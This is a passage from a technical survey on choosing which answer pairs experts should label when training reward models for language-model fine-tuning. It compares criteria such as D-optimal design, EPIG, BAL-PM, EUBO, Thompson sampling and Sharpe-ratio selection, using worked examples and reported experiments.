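D-optimal design gives credit for reducing uncertainty in any direction, whether or not the generator's outputs vary in that direction. Suppose the generator's answers are now nearly all accurate and differ only in length. A label on the accuracy pair would then improve no prediction that matters. For a target pair with feature difference $t$, a label on $x$ lowers the variance of the predicted reward difference by

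$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(t^\top V^{-1}x)^2}{1+p(1-p)\,x^\top V^{-1}x}$$

With $t = (1, 0)$, labelling the length pair reduces the variance from 0.1 to 0.098, while labelling the accuracy pair leaves it at 0.1. The length pair is now the better choice, but it helps only a little because earlier labels already covered length well.

Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) extends this reasoning beyond linear models. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, start from a target distribution $p_*$, which describes the inputs on which the model will have to make predictions. EPIG is the amount by which a candidate's label $y$ is expected to reduce the entropy of the predicted label $y_*$ for a random target $x_*$:

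$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim p_*}\left[H(y_* \mid x_*) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)\right]$$

The idea goes back to David MacKay's work in 1992, which called it mean marginal information gain, according to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021).

Calculating EPIG with an ensemble requires no retraining. For a candidate and a target, each member predicts the probabilities of the two labels separately, and multiplying these gives its probability for each of the four combinations of labels. Averaging over the members gives a joint table. EPIG measures how far this table is from the one expected if the two labels were independent, then averages that distance over many targets.

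The split pair from the previous section shows how EPIG can differ from BALD. Below are each member's probabilities that an expert prefers answer A, for that pair as the candidate and for two possible targets.

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | BALD | Information from the candidate's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.33 | – |
| Target X | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
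| Target Y | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0 |

A label on the candidate would show whether members 1 and 2 are more credible than members 3 and 4. The members split the same way on target X, so the label would also inform the prediction there. On target Y, the members within each group disagree, so the label would leave the prediction at 50/50. If the generator produced only pairs like target Y, the candidate's EPIG would be zero, but its BALD score would still be 0.33.

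A candidate's EPIG score cannot exceed its BALD score, because its label can affect other predictions only by changing beliefs about the parameters. The settled pair, on which every member agrees, scores zero on BALD and therefore on EPIG too.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the gap between BALD and useful information can grow without limit. In their example, a flexible regression model makes predictions between 0 and 1, but the labels come from points spaced further and further away. As the spacing and the number of labels grow, the BALD score of the whole set goes to infinity while the information about the predictions goes to zero. A linear reward model can't fail this badly, since its few weights affect every prediction. A deep network has many more parameters, and they are less closely tied to any particular prediction.

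They also found that BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, even though every pool came from the same distribution. A larger pool contains more unusual examples, and BALD tends to select them. This matters in practice for reward modelling, where generating more candidates is the obvious way to give a selection rule more choice. Filtering out unusual candidates in advance only partly solves the problem, because a rare candidate can share features with common ones and so be informative about them.

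In the labelling loop, the natural target distribution is the current generator's output. EPIG needs unlabelled samples from this distribution, and the generator can supply as many as required. With the 7,680 pairs per round in the study by Asghari and colleagues and 100 target pairs, the program would compare 768,000 four-cell tables, which takes little compute once the network has made its predictions. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) explains that the calculation is even simpler for Gaussian process regression with Gaussian noise, because the reduction in uncertainty doesn't depend on the label's value.

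Bickford Smith and colleagues report that EPIG often led to better predictions than BALD, and that the gains were largest when much of the pool was irrelevant to the target. Their experiments used classification tasks rather than human preferences. Melo and colleagues name prediction-oriented criteria as future work for language models. A later section describes how Nahal and colleagues tried EPIG with chemists.

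### Choosing a batch

Even a good score for single candidates can produce a poor batch. Suppose the model starts with one unit of information about length and one about accuracy. The pool contains two nearly identical length pairs, each of which would add 4 units about length, and an accuracy pair that would add 3 units about accuracy. Scored separately, each length pair has a D-optimal gain of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ and the accuracy pair has a gain of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. With a budget of two labels, taking the highest scores selects both length pairs.

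The determinant for the whole batch instead favours one pair of each kind. Two length pairs raise the information about length to 9 and leave the information about accuracy at 1, so their joint gain is $\ln 9 = 2.20$, well below the 3.22 from adding their separate scores. One pair of each kind gives $\ln(5 \times 4) = 3.00$. The determinant penalises redundancy without a separate diversity term because it multiplies information across different directions but only adds it within the same direction.

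Finding the batch with the largest determinant is a hard combinatorial problem, as *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. There are far too many ways to choose 125 pairs out of 20,000 to check them all. But the log-determinant has diminishing returns, meaning that a label adds less when the batch already contains more. This guarantees that a greedy procedure that takes the best pair, updates $V$ and then takes the next best will achieve at least 63% of the largest possible gain.

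Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation. They imagine labelling the entire pool, calculate for each pair how much the determinant would fall if that pair's weight were reduced slightly, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. In the example, labelling everything would give 9 units about length and 4 about accuracy. Each length pair scores 4/9, or 0.44, and the accuracy pair scores 3/4, so the program takes the accuracy pair and one of the length pairs. If the pool contains $n$ identical pairs, each scores at most $1/n$. The approximation is most accurate when the batch contains nearly the whole pool, but Shen and colleagues use it to pick between 0.6% and 5% of the pool.

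BatchBALD, the batch version of BALD, measures the information that all the labels in a batch jointly carry about the parameters. An exact calculation has to cover every combination of answers, which means more than a million combinations for 20 comparisons. Melo and colleagues consider even the greedy approximations too slow for language-model work.

Their own method, BAL-PM, leaves BALD as it is and adds a term for the variety of prompts:

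$$\mathrm{BALD}(x, A, B) + \beta\,H(\text{labelled prompts} \cup \{x\})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, A and B are its two answers, and $\beta$ balances the two terms. The entropy $H$ is high when the labelled prompts are spread widely over the language model's feature space. The program estimates it by finding the distance from each prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the full dataset, labelled or not, and counting the labelled prompts within that distance. A prompt in a sparse region with few labelled neighbours gets a high score. After each choice, the program updates the counts around the chosen prompt before picking the next. The BALD scores stay the same until the batch is complete, so filling a batch takes little computation.

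Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM in five runs on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving had used. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human choices equally well, measured by average log-likelihood on unseen pairs. On a separate set of 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, which it never trained on, it needed 68% fewer. BALD alone did no better than random selection on the Reddit data but did better on the news summaries. When models of 70 and 140 billion parameters replaced the seven-billion-parameter base model, BAL-PM still needed 31% to 33% fewer labels on the Reddit data.

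BAL-PM also did better than three variants of BALD that add randomness to the selection, which suggests that variety among prompts helped more than random departures from the ranking. But this dataset leaves unusually large room for prompt variety to help. It has nearly 93,000 comparisons of answers to only about 14,000 distinct prompts, or between six and seven per prompt, so a rule that ignores repetition can waste many labels. The gain would probably be smaller where each prompt appears only once, as in the experiments by Asghari and colleagues and by Melikidze and colleagues.

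The entropy term also has the weakness that EPIG was designed to avoid. It favours prompts that are unlike the labelled ones, whether or not anyone will write anything similar. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that BAL-PM could give high scores to nonsense prompts if these are scattered across the feature space. They didn't train a generator on the resulting reward models, so they measured the savings for predicting preferences, not for the quality of the final outputs.

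### Choosing every pair in advance

D-optimal design can also choose the entire dataset before any labels arrive. Scheid and colleagues analyse this case mathematically, without experiments. They assume that the reward is linear in $d$ known features and that the feature vectors and the true weight vector have length at most 1.

Without labels, $p$ can't be estimated, so the design uses $xx^\top$ without the factor $p(1-p)$. This omission has little effect under the paper's assumptions, which limit reward differences to at most 2, so $p$ lies between 0.12 and 0.88 and $p(1-p)$ between 0.105 and 0.25. The method calculates each pair's share of the labels and multiplies it by $T$, the total number of labels available. Experts may label the same pair many times, which can be worthwhile when the answers are noisy and the pair is the best available measure of some direction.

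By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960, the design with the largest determinant also minimises the largest predictive variance over all the pairs, an aim known as G-optimality. With $T$ labels, that variance is of order $d/T$. The reward model's error on any pair is at most the pair's standard deviation multiplied by the overall error in the model's weights. The standard deviation is at most of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, and the error in the weights, measured on the scale set by the design, grows like $\sqrt{d}$. This gives a simple regret of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the regret takes about four times as many labels. Scheid and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

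The theorem justifies the method's rate of improvement but doesn't give a useful label budget. It applies only when $T$ is at least $d^2$, or a million labels for 1,000 features, whereas Scheid and colleagues put typical datasets at 1,000 to 100,000 labels. The constants are also large, so with 100 features it takes more than 30 million labels to guarantee regret below 2, the highest value possible under their assumptions. Real performance may be far better than the guarantee, but only experiments could show that.

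The analysis also explains why comparing the best answers is not always most informative. Choosing between two excellent answers with nearly the same features reveals little about the weights, and comparing either with a worse answer from another region reveals more. However, the guarantee requires all candidates to be available at the start. Scheid and colleagues show that when answers arrive one prompt at a time, no selection rule can guarantee convergence for every sequence. For example, the answers might differ only in length for every prompt except the last, whose answers differ only in accuracy.

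*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that uses D-optimality to select both the annotator and the conversation. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) adapts optimal design to language-model judges with systematic biases, which the section on noisy labels covers.

### D-optimal design on language-model answers

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods, including D-optimal design, entropy sampling, BatchBALD and a version of the determinant that leaves out $p(1-p)$. They took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and answers from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. The reward model was a small network with three hidden layers on top of fixed text embeddings, and an existing reward model supplied the labels. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each,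 sampled 20,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs, and chose 125 to 1,000 of them to label.

Shen and colleagues judged each reward model by how well it ranked 500 answers to the same unseen prompt and by the oracle's score for its top-ranked answer. Over five runs, D-optimal design outperformed the other methods on both measures, and its results varied less between runs. They present these results as learning curves and don't calculate how many labels the method saved. The paper later appeared at a machine-learning conference as *Active Reward Modeling*.

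In tests, D-optimal design did well both with and without the information from earlier rounds. This is slightly surprising, since a version that ignores earlier labels can choose the same directions in every round. Perhaps variety within the batch accounted for most of the benefit, or perhaps the fresh prompts in each round prevented much repetition. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved both versions, while the other methods showed no clear trend with batch size.

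The same experiments tested comparisons across prompts, in which the labeller chooses between answers to two different prompts. Such comparisons made learning more efficient for every method, most of all for entropy sampling. A likely reason is that answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their wording, so their feature differences are small and cover few directions. Pairs from different prompts have large, varied differences even when the criterion doesn't select for them.

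It is less certain that experts could supply these labels. An oracle gives every answer a number, so it can compare a recipe with a piece of tax advice as easily as it compares two recipes. A person might find the first comparison difficult or even meaningless. The oracle's labels may also be partly arbitrary. If it learned only from choices between answers to the same prompt, the difference between its rewards for answers to different prompts has no firm basis. However, the reward models ranked answers to the same prompt better after training on these labels, so the labels must have contained useful information.

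### Broad coverage and close calls

Zhao and Jun object that D-optimal and G-optimal design reduce uncertainty even where the order of two answers is already clear. Suppose the estimated reward difference for one pair is 3, with a margin of error of 2. The true difference lies between 1 and 5, so the first answer is almost certainly better. Another pair has an estimate of 0.2 and a margin of error of 0.5, so either answer could be better. G-optimal design would concentrate on the first pair because its margin of error is larger, although only a label for the second pair could change which answer the model ranks higher.

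Their greedy rule scores each pair by its margin of error minus the absolute value of its estimated reward difference. The first pair scores −1 and the second scores 0.3, so the rule selects the second. Zhao and Jun compare this rule with a G-optimal rule on $d$ pairs that have no features in common, where one reward difference is a small number $\varepsilon$ and all the others are 1. The G-optimal rule spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to order every pair correctly. The greedy rule needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$ because it stops labelling the easy pairs early. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels for the G-optimal rule and 200 for the greedy rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

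This example favours the greedy rule because a label on one pair gives no information about any other, so broad coverage has no extra value. It also treats every mistake as equally serious. With a reward difference of 0.1, experts choose the better answer only 52% of the time, and a reward model that gets that pair wrong does the generator little harm. The greedy rule would give half of its 200 labels to this one pair.

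On real preferences, coverage and close calls both seem to matter, but at different stages. Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on fixed features from a two-billion-parameter language model, using the Anthropic helpful and harmless comparisons. They selected 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs closest to 50/50, started slowly but eventually did about as well as the greedy rule. Over the whole experiment, the greedy rule outperformed both.

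D-optimal design may stall because the weight it gives each pair, $p(1-p)$ under the current estimate, hardly varies. The weight is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.21 at $p = 0.7$, so when most predictions are moderate, the ranking depends almost entirely on the features. Such a ranking is useful while the labelled pairs leave some feature directions uncovered. Once they cover every direction, the remaining errors are mostly on close pairs, which D-optimal design barely favours. This explanation is more plausible than Zhao and Jun's, which is that the design makes no use of the labels it collects, because the weight in their own formula depends on those labels through the estimate of $p$.

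Shen and colleagues did not report a similar stall. Their reward model's features could change as labels arrived, each round brought new prompts, and the labels came from an oracle rather than people. Any of these differences could have kept broad coverage useful for longer.

Concentrating on close pairs from the start can use up labels on pairs that teach nearly the same thing. Zhao and Jun built an artificial pool of 60 easy pairs, each with its own direction, and 40 hard pairs that differed almost only in size and sign. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the hard pairs, so it kept collecting information about the same direction. Even after 20,000 labels, it had confidently ordered significantly fewer pairs than any other method. The pool was designed to expose this weakness, but a generator that has started producing variations on one kind of answer could create a similar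 pool.

The greedy rule's advantage was smaller when the reward models were used to choose answers. Zhao and Jun generated eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, selected the one each reward model rated highest, and scored the selected answers with two larger reward models. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at three labelling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was one of its smaller leads, and some of the confidence intervals in the comparison included zero.

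## Expected improvement and other criteria that favour high-reward candidates

None of the criteria described so far depends on how good the candidates are. Two terrible answers can get the same priority for labelling as two excellent ones if the reward model is equally uncertain which of each pair is better. But training moves the generator towards outputs with high predicted rewards, so the reward model's errors do most harm at the top of its range. The generator will avoid a terrible answer whether the reward model gives it −5 or its true reward of −3, but if the reward model gives 5 to a mediocre answer whose true reward is 1, the generator will learn to write more answers like it.

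Labelling the candidates with the highest predicted rewards would catch many of these overestimates, but it would miss an excellent answer that the reward model underrates. The generator learns to produce such an answer less often and may stop producing it altogether, after which experts can't label it to correct the mistake. A useful criterion therefore has to combine the predicted reward with its uncertainty.

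### Expected improvement

Expected improvement comes from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best option when each measurement takes a lot of resources. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) traces the criterion to work by Mockus in 1977.

Suppose that a label reveals a candidate's reward $f$ exactly, as a laboratory assay might for a molecule, and that the best reward found so far is $f^*$. The improvement from labelling the candidate is $f - f^*$ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Before the label arrives, the prediction for $f$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so $f = \mu + \sigma u$, where $u$ is a standard normal variable. The candidate beats $f^*$ when $u$ is greater than $-z$, with $z = (\mu - f^*)/\sigma$. Averaging the improvement gives

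$$\mathrm{EI} = \int_{-z}^{\infty} (\mu - f^* + \sigma u)\,\varphi(u)\,du = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The probability that $u$ exceeds $-z$ is $\Phi(z)$, which gives the first term. The integral of $u\varphi(u)$ over the same range is $\varphi(z)$, which gives the second.

Suppose $f^* = 1$ and the pool contains three candidates:

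| Candidate | $\mu$ | $\sigma$ | Chance of beating $f^*$ | Average gain if it does | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Promising | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.198 |
| Long shot | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.064 |

A greedy rule selects the safe candidate for labelling because it has the highest mean, while a rule that maximises uncertainty selects the long shot. Expected improvement selects the promising candidate, which has a lower mean than the safe one but could turn out to be far better. The long shot would gain slightly more than the promising candidate if it succeeded, but it is less than a third as likely to succeed.

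An upper confidence bound combines the same two numbers more simply, as $\mu + \beta\sigma$, where the experimenter sets $\beta$. Experts then label the candidate with the highest bound. In this pool, that is the safe candidate when $\beta$ is below 0.44, the promising one between 0.44 and 3, and the long shot above 3. Expected improvement has no such setting, but it depends just as much on a good estimate of $\sigma$. If an ensemble estimated the promising candidate's $\sigma$ as 0.1 instead of 1.0, the candidate's expected improvement would fall to almost zero. Gleave and Irving's finding that ensemble variance was a poor guide to error is a problem for these criteria too.

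Expected improvement also counts only the reward of the labelled candidate. If a label showed that a whole family of molecules was promising, the criterion would add nothing for the unlabelled molecules in that family.

### When labels are comparisons

The formula requires labels that give a candidate's reward, but an expert who chooses between two answers only indicates which is better. The best reward so far, $f^*$, must then be estimated, usually as the highest predicted mean among the candidates already compared. In language-model work there may be no earlier candidate to improve on, because rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt and many studies label just one pair per prompt.

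González and colleagues replace the unobserved reward with the Copeland score, which measures how many of the other candidates a given candidate would beat. Their version of expected improvement picks the comparison that would raise the best candidate's score most, averaged over the two possible outcomes. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) object in *qEUBO* that the score requires integrating over every possible option, which is impractical even with a moderate number of variables. The objection is weaker when the pool is 16 answers to one prompt, because the integral becomes a sum over the other 15 answers.

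A more general approach is to calculate the expected value of information, which is how much a label is expected to improve the decision that follows it. If the decision is to recommend one option, the value of comparing A with B is

$$V(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_x \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid \text{answer}]\right]$$

minus the highest mean before the comparison, which is the same for every pair. The inner expectation updates every option's predicted reward after the expert's answer, and the maximum selects the best of them. This gives credit for what a label teaches about other candidates.

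In reward-model fine-tuning, the decision is which generator to use. An exact calculation would require retraining the reward model and the generator for both possible answers to every candidate pair. With the 7,680 pairs in each of Asghari and colleagues' rounds, both models would have to be retrained 15,360 times to choose one pair to label.

Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, found a shortcut for recommending one option. The expected utility of the best option (EUBO) is the average reward of whichever of the two options is better:

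$$\mathrm{EUBO}(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{f(A), f(B)\}\right]$$

If experts never make mistakes, the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest value of information. The proof has two steps:

1. After the comparison, one could always recommend the option that the expert chose, which has an average reward of EUBO(A, B). The best recommendation is at least as good, so $V(A,B)$ is at least EUBO(A, B).
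2. For any pair, let A′ and B′ be the options one would recommend after each of the two possible answers. The final recommendation is always one of these, so its average reward can't exceed EUBO(A′, B′). No pair can therefore have a higher $V$ than the highest EUBO in the pool.

EUBO equals B's mean plus the expected improvement of A over B. When the predictions are Gaussian, the formula above gives this improvement, with B's mean in place of $f^*$ and the standard deviation of $f(A) - f(B)$ in place of $\sigma$. An ensemble gives a simpler estimate, which is the larger of the two rewards each member predicts, averaged over the members.

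Astudillo and colleagues extend EUBO to choices among more than two options. They also compare it with batch expected improvement, an earlier adaptation that scores a pair by how far the better option is expected to exceed $f^*$. The two formulas look similar but can select very different pairs.

In the three-candidate example, suppose the incumbent (the best option so far) has a known reward of 1 and the other estimates are independent. Batch expected improvement selects the promising candidate and the long shot for comparison, because that pair scores 0.25 and the incumbent and the promising candidate score 0.20. If the promising candidate wins, its mean rises from 0.50 to 0.70. If the long shot wins, its mean rises from −1 to 0.74. Both are still below 1, so neither answer changes the recommendation.

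EUBO instead compares the promising candidate with the incumbent. The promising candidate has a 31% chance of winning, which would raise its mean to 1.64. The expected gain is 0.198, the same as the candidate's expected improvement in the original example.

Batch expected improvement leaves out the incumbent, which makes sense when each label measures a reward, because the incumbent's reward is already known. When labels are comparisons, however, comparing a new candidate with the incumbent is the main way to find out whether the candidate is better. Astudillo and colleagues prove that batch expected improvement can stay a fixed distance below the best option however many questions experts answer. EUBO converges on the best option if the pool is finite and some technical conditions hold.

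EUBO is no longer exactly optimal when experts make mistakes. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, Astudillo and colleagues prove that EUBO falls at most 0.28 reward units short of the best that error-free answers could achieve. This bound is uninformative in the example, where the possible loss was only 0.198. It is useful only when reward differences are large compared with the noise in experts' choices.

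Astudillo and colleagues tested the criteria on three mathematical functions and three problems built from real data, covering car design, sushi preferences and an animation of fire. Simulated people answered 150 questions with some noise, and each result was averaged over 50 or 100 runs. With two options per question, EUBO did best on all the problems except car design. Batch expected improvement did about as well early on but tended to stop improving later. In another test that started with a good, well-measured incumbent, batch expected improvement made little progress while EUBO continued to improve. Asking for the best of four options instead of two reduced the number of questions needed, although each question takes a real expert longer to answer.

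Most of these problems had only four to seven variables, and the experiments used Gaussian processes, which are likely to estimate uncertainty far better than an ensemble on a language model. Each problem also had one best option, whereas a generator has to produce good answers to many prompts. Astudillo and colleagues leave to future work problems where the best option depends on context.

Fewer studies have tested expected improvement for fine-tuning reward models. Melikidze and colleagues compared nine ways of selecting pairs for language models but did not include expected improvement or EUBO. The case for using either with a reward model therefore rests on theory and on results from much smaller problems.

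### Confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Most of the reward-seeking rules researchers have tried on language models come from the duelling bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly shows people two options and learns which one they prefer. The usual aim is low regret, meaning that the options the program shows while learning are nearly as good as the best one.

Melikidze and colleagues score each answer with an ensemble and set its lower and upper confidence bounds at the mean reward minus and plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They make an optimistic estimate of the probability that one answer beats another by putting the first answer's upper bound and the second's lower bound into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a pessimistic estimate, they use the first answer's lower bound and the second's upper bound.

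Suppose a prompt has five answers with these bounds:

| Answer | Mean reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.0 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| D | −0.5 | −2.1 | 1.1 |
| E | −3.0 | −3.4 | −2.6 |

Five of the rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested use these bounds:

| Rule | How it chooses a pair | Pair chosen here | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
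| InfoMax | Widest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic probabilities | C and D | Less uncertainty, whatever the reward |
| Double Thompson sampling | Best answer in each of two random draws of the rewards | Nearly always A and B | Low regret |
| MaxMinLCB | Answer with the best worst-case pessimistic probability, and the rival that produces that worst case | A and B | Low regret |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | Best answer in one random draw and worst in another | A and E, or sometimes B and E | A large quality gap, with some exploration |
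| DeltaUCB | Highest optimistic probability that one answer beats the other | A and E | The largest plausible quality gap |

InfoMax chooses C and D because C's chance of beating D could be anywhere from 5% to 98%. The label would reduce a lot of uncertainty, but both answers are probably worse than A. MaxMinLCB first chooses A, because the lower bound on its chance of winning is at least 40% against every rival. It then chooses B, the rival against which that bound is 40%.

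Thompson sampling draws one set of plausible rewards at random and picks the best candidate under that draw. A candidate's chance of selection is therefore its probability of being the best. In the earlier three-candidate example, Thompson sampling would choose the safe one about 59% of the time, the promising one 33% of the time and the long shot the rest of the time. Double Thompson sampling makes two draws to get a pair. If both draws produce the same winner, it repeats the second draw until the winners differ. If they still match after a set number of attempts, it picks the second candidate at random.

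Thompson sampling needs a probability distribution over reward functions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, note that computing and sampling from such a distribution is intractable for nearly all reward models built on large language models. A practical version can use the rewards from a randomly chosen ensemble member. The version used by Melikidze and colleagues draws each answer's reward separately and uniformly between its bounds.

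Separate bounds for each answer can overstate the uncertainty about a pair. Suppose one ensemble member gives two answers rewards of 0 and 1, while another gives them 2 and 3. The second answer is better by 1 in both cases, so both members make the same prediction about the expert's choice. But each answer's reward differs by 2 between members, which makes its bounds wide. This can easily happen because training on comparisons doesn't fix the absolute level of the rewards. Melikidze and colleagues reduce the problem with a training penalty that keeps each pair's rewards centred near zero. EUBO avoids it when comparing pairs for one prompt, because adding a constant to all of one member's rewards changes every pair's score equally.

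Low regret is also a poor match for the purpose of expert labelling. Showing a chatbot's users two poor answers serves them badly, so a bandit algorithm has good reason to avoid it. But a paid expert loses nothing by reading a poor answer, and a comparison that includes one may improve the reward model more.

### An early test on language models

Before these comparisons, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* what they believed were the first results showing a substantial benefit from active exploration in tuning large language models. In each round, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers to each of 32 prompts, and a selection rule chose two answers per prompt. The reward model was a small network on top of Nano's frozen features. A simulated rater based on the larger Gemini Pro model labelled each pair by choosing an answer at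 random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

They compared double Thompson sampling with three other rules:

- Passive exploration takes two answers at random from the language model.
- Boltzmann exploration chooses answers with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the predicted reward and $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau = 1$, an answer that is one point better is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. At $\tau = 0.25$, it is 55 times as likely.
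- Infomax chooses the pair with the highest ensemble variance, a slightly different score from the interval width that Melikidze and colleagues call InfoMax.

Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer labels than passive exploration to reach high performance, and it also outperformed Boltzmann exploration and infomax. Boltzmann exploration had been the best of many rules that used a single reward estimate, so the better results from double Thompson sampling suggest that the uncertainty estimates helped. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax did worse because it can select answers for labelling that earlier feedback has shown to be poor.

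The evaluation suited double Thompson sampling because a reward model needed only to identify the top answer to do well. The generator stayed fixed while the reward model picked the best of several Nano answers to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the simulated rater compared that answer with an ordinary one from Nano. The result is therefore stronger evidence for double Thompson sampling when the reward model chooses among finished answers than when it is used to train a generator. Later work by Asghari and colleagues used information-directed exploration, which the next section covers.

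### Seeking a large quality gap

From the five answers, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB both select A and B, whose predicted rewards differ by only 0.4. At that gap, an expert would prefer the better answer only about 60% of the time. The label helps find the best answer, but as training data it is noisy and compares only two good answers.

DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose, are instead designed to select pairs of answers that differ widely in quality. They are based on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that this difference matters more for training than how good either answer is. Both rules beat random choice in tests that a later section describes.

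This is an odd way to use a label by the standards of the information-based criteria. Even the pessimistic estimate gives A a 99% chance of beating E, so the expert's answer would reveal almost nothing. BALD and D-optimal design use labels to reduce uncertainty, while DRTS and DeltaUCB use the labelled pairs as training examples for a model. When the outcome is this certain, it may be possible to do without the expert, as the heuristic that pairs a large Qwen model with a small one does.

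The confidence bounds still allow some exploration. If E weren't in the pool, DeltaUCB would compare A with D, whose reward could be anywhere from −2.1 to 1.1. The expert's choice would then be less certain, and an unexpected win for D would correct a serious mistake.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, also select large gaps, but for a different reason. Their generator trains by DPO, and they use the implicit reward that DPO defines, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln\left(p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)\right)$, which is high when training has made answer $y$ more likely than it was under the original model. The selection has two stages:

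1. Take a large batch of prompts and keep those with the highest entropy over the generator's possible answers. The program estimates this entropy by sampling answers and averaging the negative logarithm of their probabilities.
2. Generate two answers to each remaining prompt and label the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

The first-stage entropy measures uncertainty about what the generator might write, not about which answer an expert would prefer. The program adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so prompts that call for long answers will tend to score higher.

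Muldrew and colleagues argue that choosing pairs with large gaps will find those that the model has confidently ranked the wrong way round, which produce large training updates. As in reward-model training, each pair's weight is the probability the model gave to the opposite of the expert's choice, so a pair with a gap of 4 has a weight of 0.98 if the model was wrong and 0.02 if it was right. A tied pair always has a weight of 0.5. If the model is wrong about 20% of pairs with a gap of 4, their average weight is only 0.21. The average would exceed 0.5 only if the model were wrong about more than half of them.

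The size of an update also depends on how differently the two answers affect the model's weights, so large gaps could still produce larger updates. But the argument about confident mistakes doesn't establish this, and any benefit may come from the clearer contrast between the answers, as with DeltaUCB. The rule also can't rank anything at the start, because every implicit reward is zero until training changes the generator.

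### The Sharpe-ratio rule

Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, use the Sharpe ratio to choose which pairs of answers experts should label. In finance, this ratio divides an investment's average return by its standard deviation, so it penalises risk. Here the return is the size of the DPO training update, which can take two values depending on which answer the expert prefers. The rule selects the pairs with the highest ratios, with the aim of getting a large update whichever answer the expert prefers.

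One example is a sensible answer paired with gibberish. An expert is unlikely to prefer the gibberish, but the update would be very large if they did, so the average update could be high even though the pair would teach the model little. Dividing by the standard deviation lowers such a pair's score.

There are two versions of the rule. SHARP assumes that each answer has a 50% chance of winning, while W-SHARP uses the probabilities from the implicit reward. Belakaria and colleagues derive formulas that avoid calculating the updates themselves. If $d$ is the gap between the two implicit rewards, those formulas simplify to

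$$\mathrm{SHARP} = \coth\frac{|d|}{2}, \qquad \text{W-SHARP} = \frac{1}{\sinh(|d|/2)}$$

| Gap in implicit reward | SHARP | W-SHARP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.28 |

Both scores always fall as the gap grows, so both select the pairs closest to 50/50. This makes them equivalent to the margin and entropy criteria computed with DPO's implicit reward. The size of the update cancels out of the formula, so the rule doesn't favour large updates, although it was meant to. Two almost identical answers would score very highly, even though a label on them would hardly change the model.

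Belakaria and colleagues tested the rule on three language models, the largest with eight billion parameters, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons and a set of Reddit comments. At each step they drew 384 pairs and labelled 64 of them, up to a total of 28,672 labelled pairs. They used GPT-4o to judge how often the trained model's answers were better than the preferred answers in the datasets. Both versions had higher win rates than DPO trained on unselected pairs, by up to 5%.

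The two versions performed similarly, which Belakaria and colleagues take as a sign that prior estimates of the expert's choice may not be needed. A simpler explanation is that the two formulas would select the same pairs from any given batch and model, so differences between their results must come from chance variation in training. The study also didn't compare either version with another active learning rule, so it doesn't show any advantage over ordinary uncertainty sampling.

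Belakaria and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Muldrew and colleagues, who also report an improvement over random selection in DPO but choose pairs with the largest gaps instead of the smallest. One possible reason is that the pairs came from different sources. Belakaria and colleagues used existing datasets, in which a near-tie may contain two quite different answers that the model hasn't learned to rank. Muldrew and colleagues generated both answers with the current model, so a near-tie may often contain two similar answers.

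## Selection when the generator is retrained between rounds

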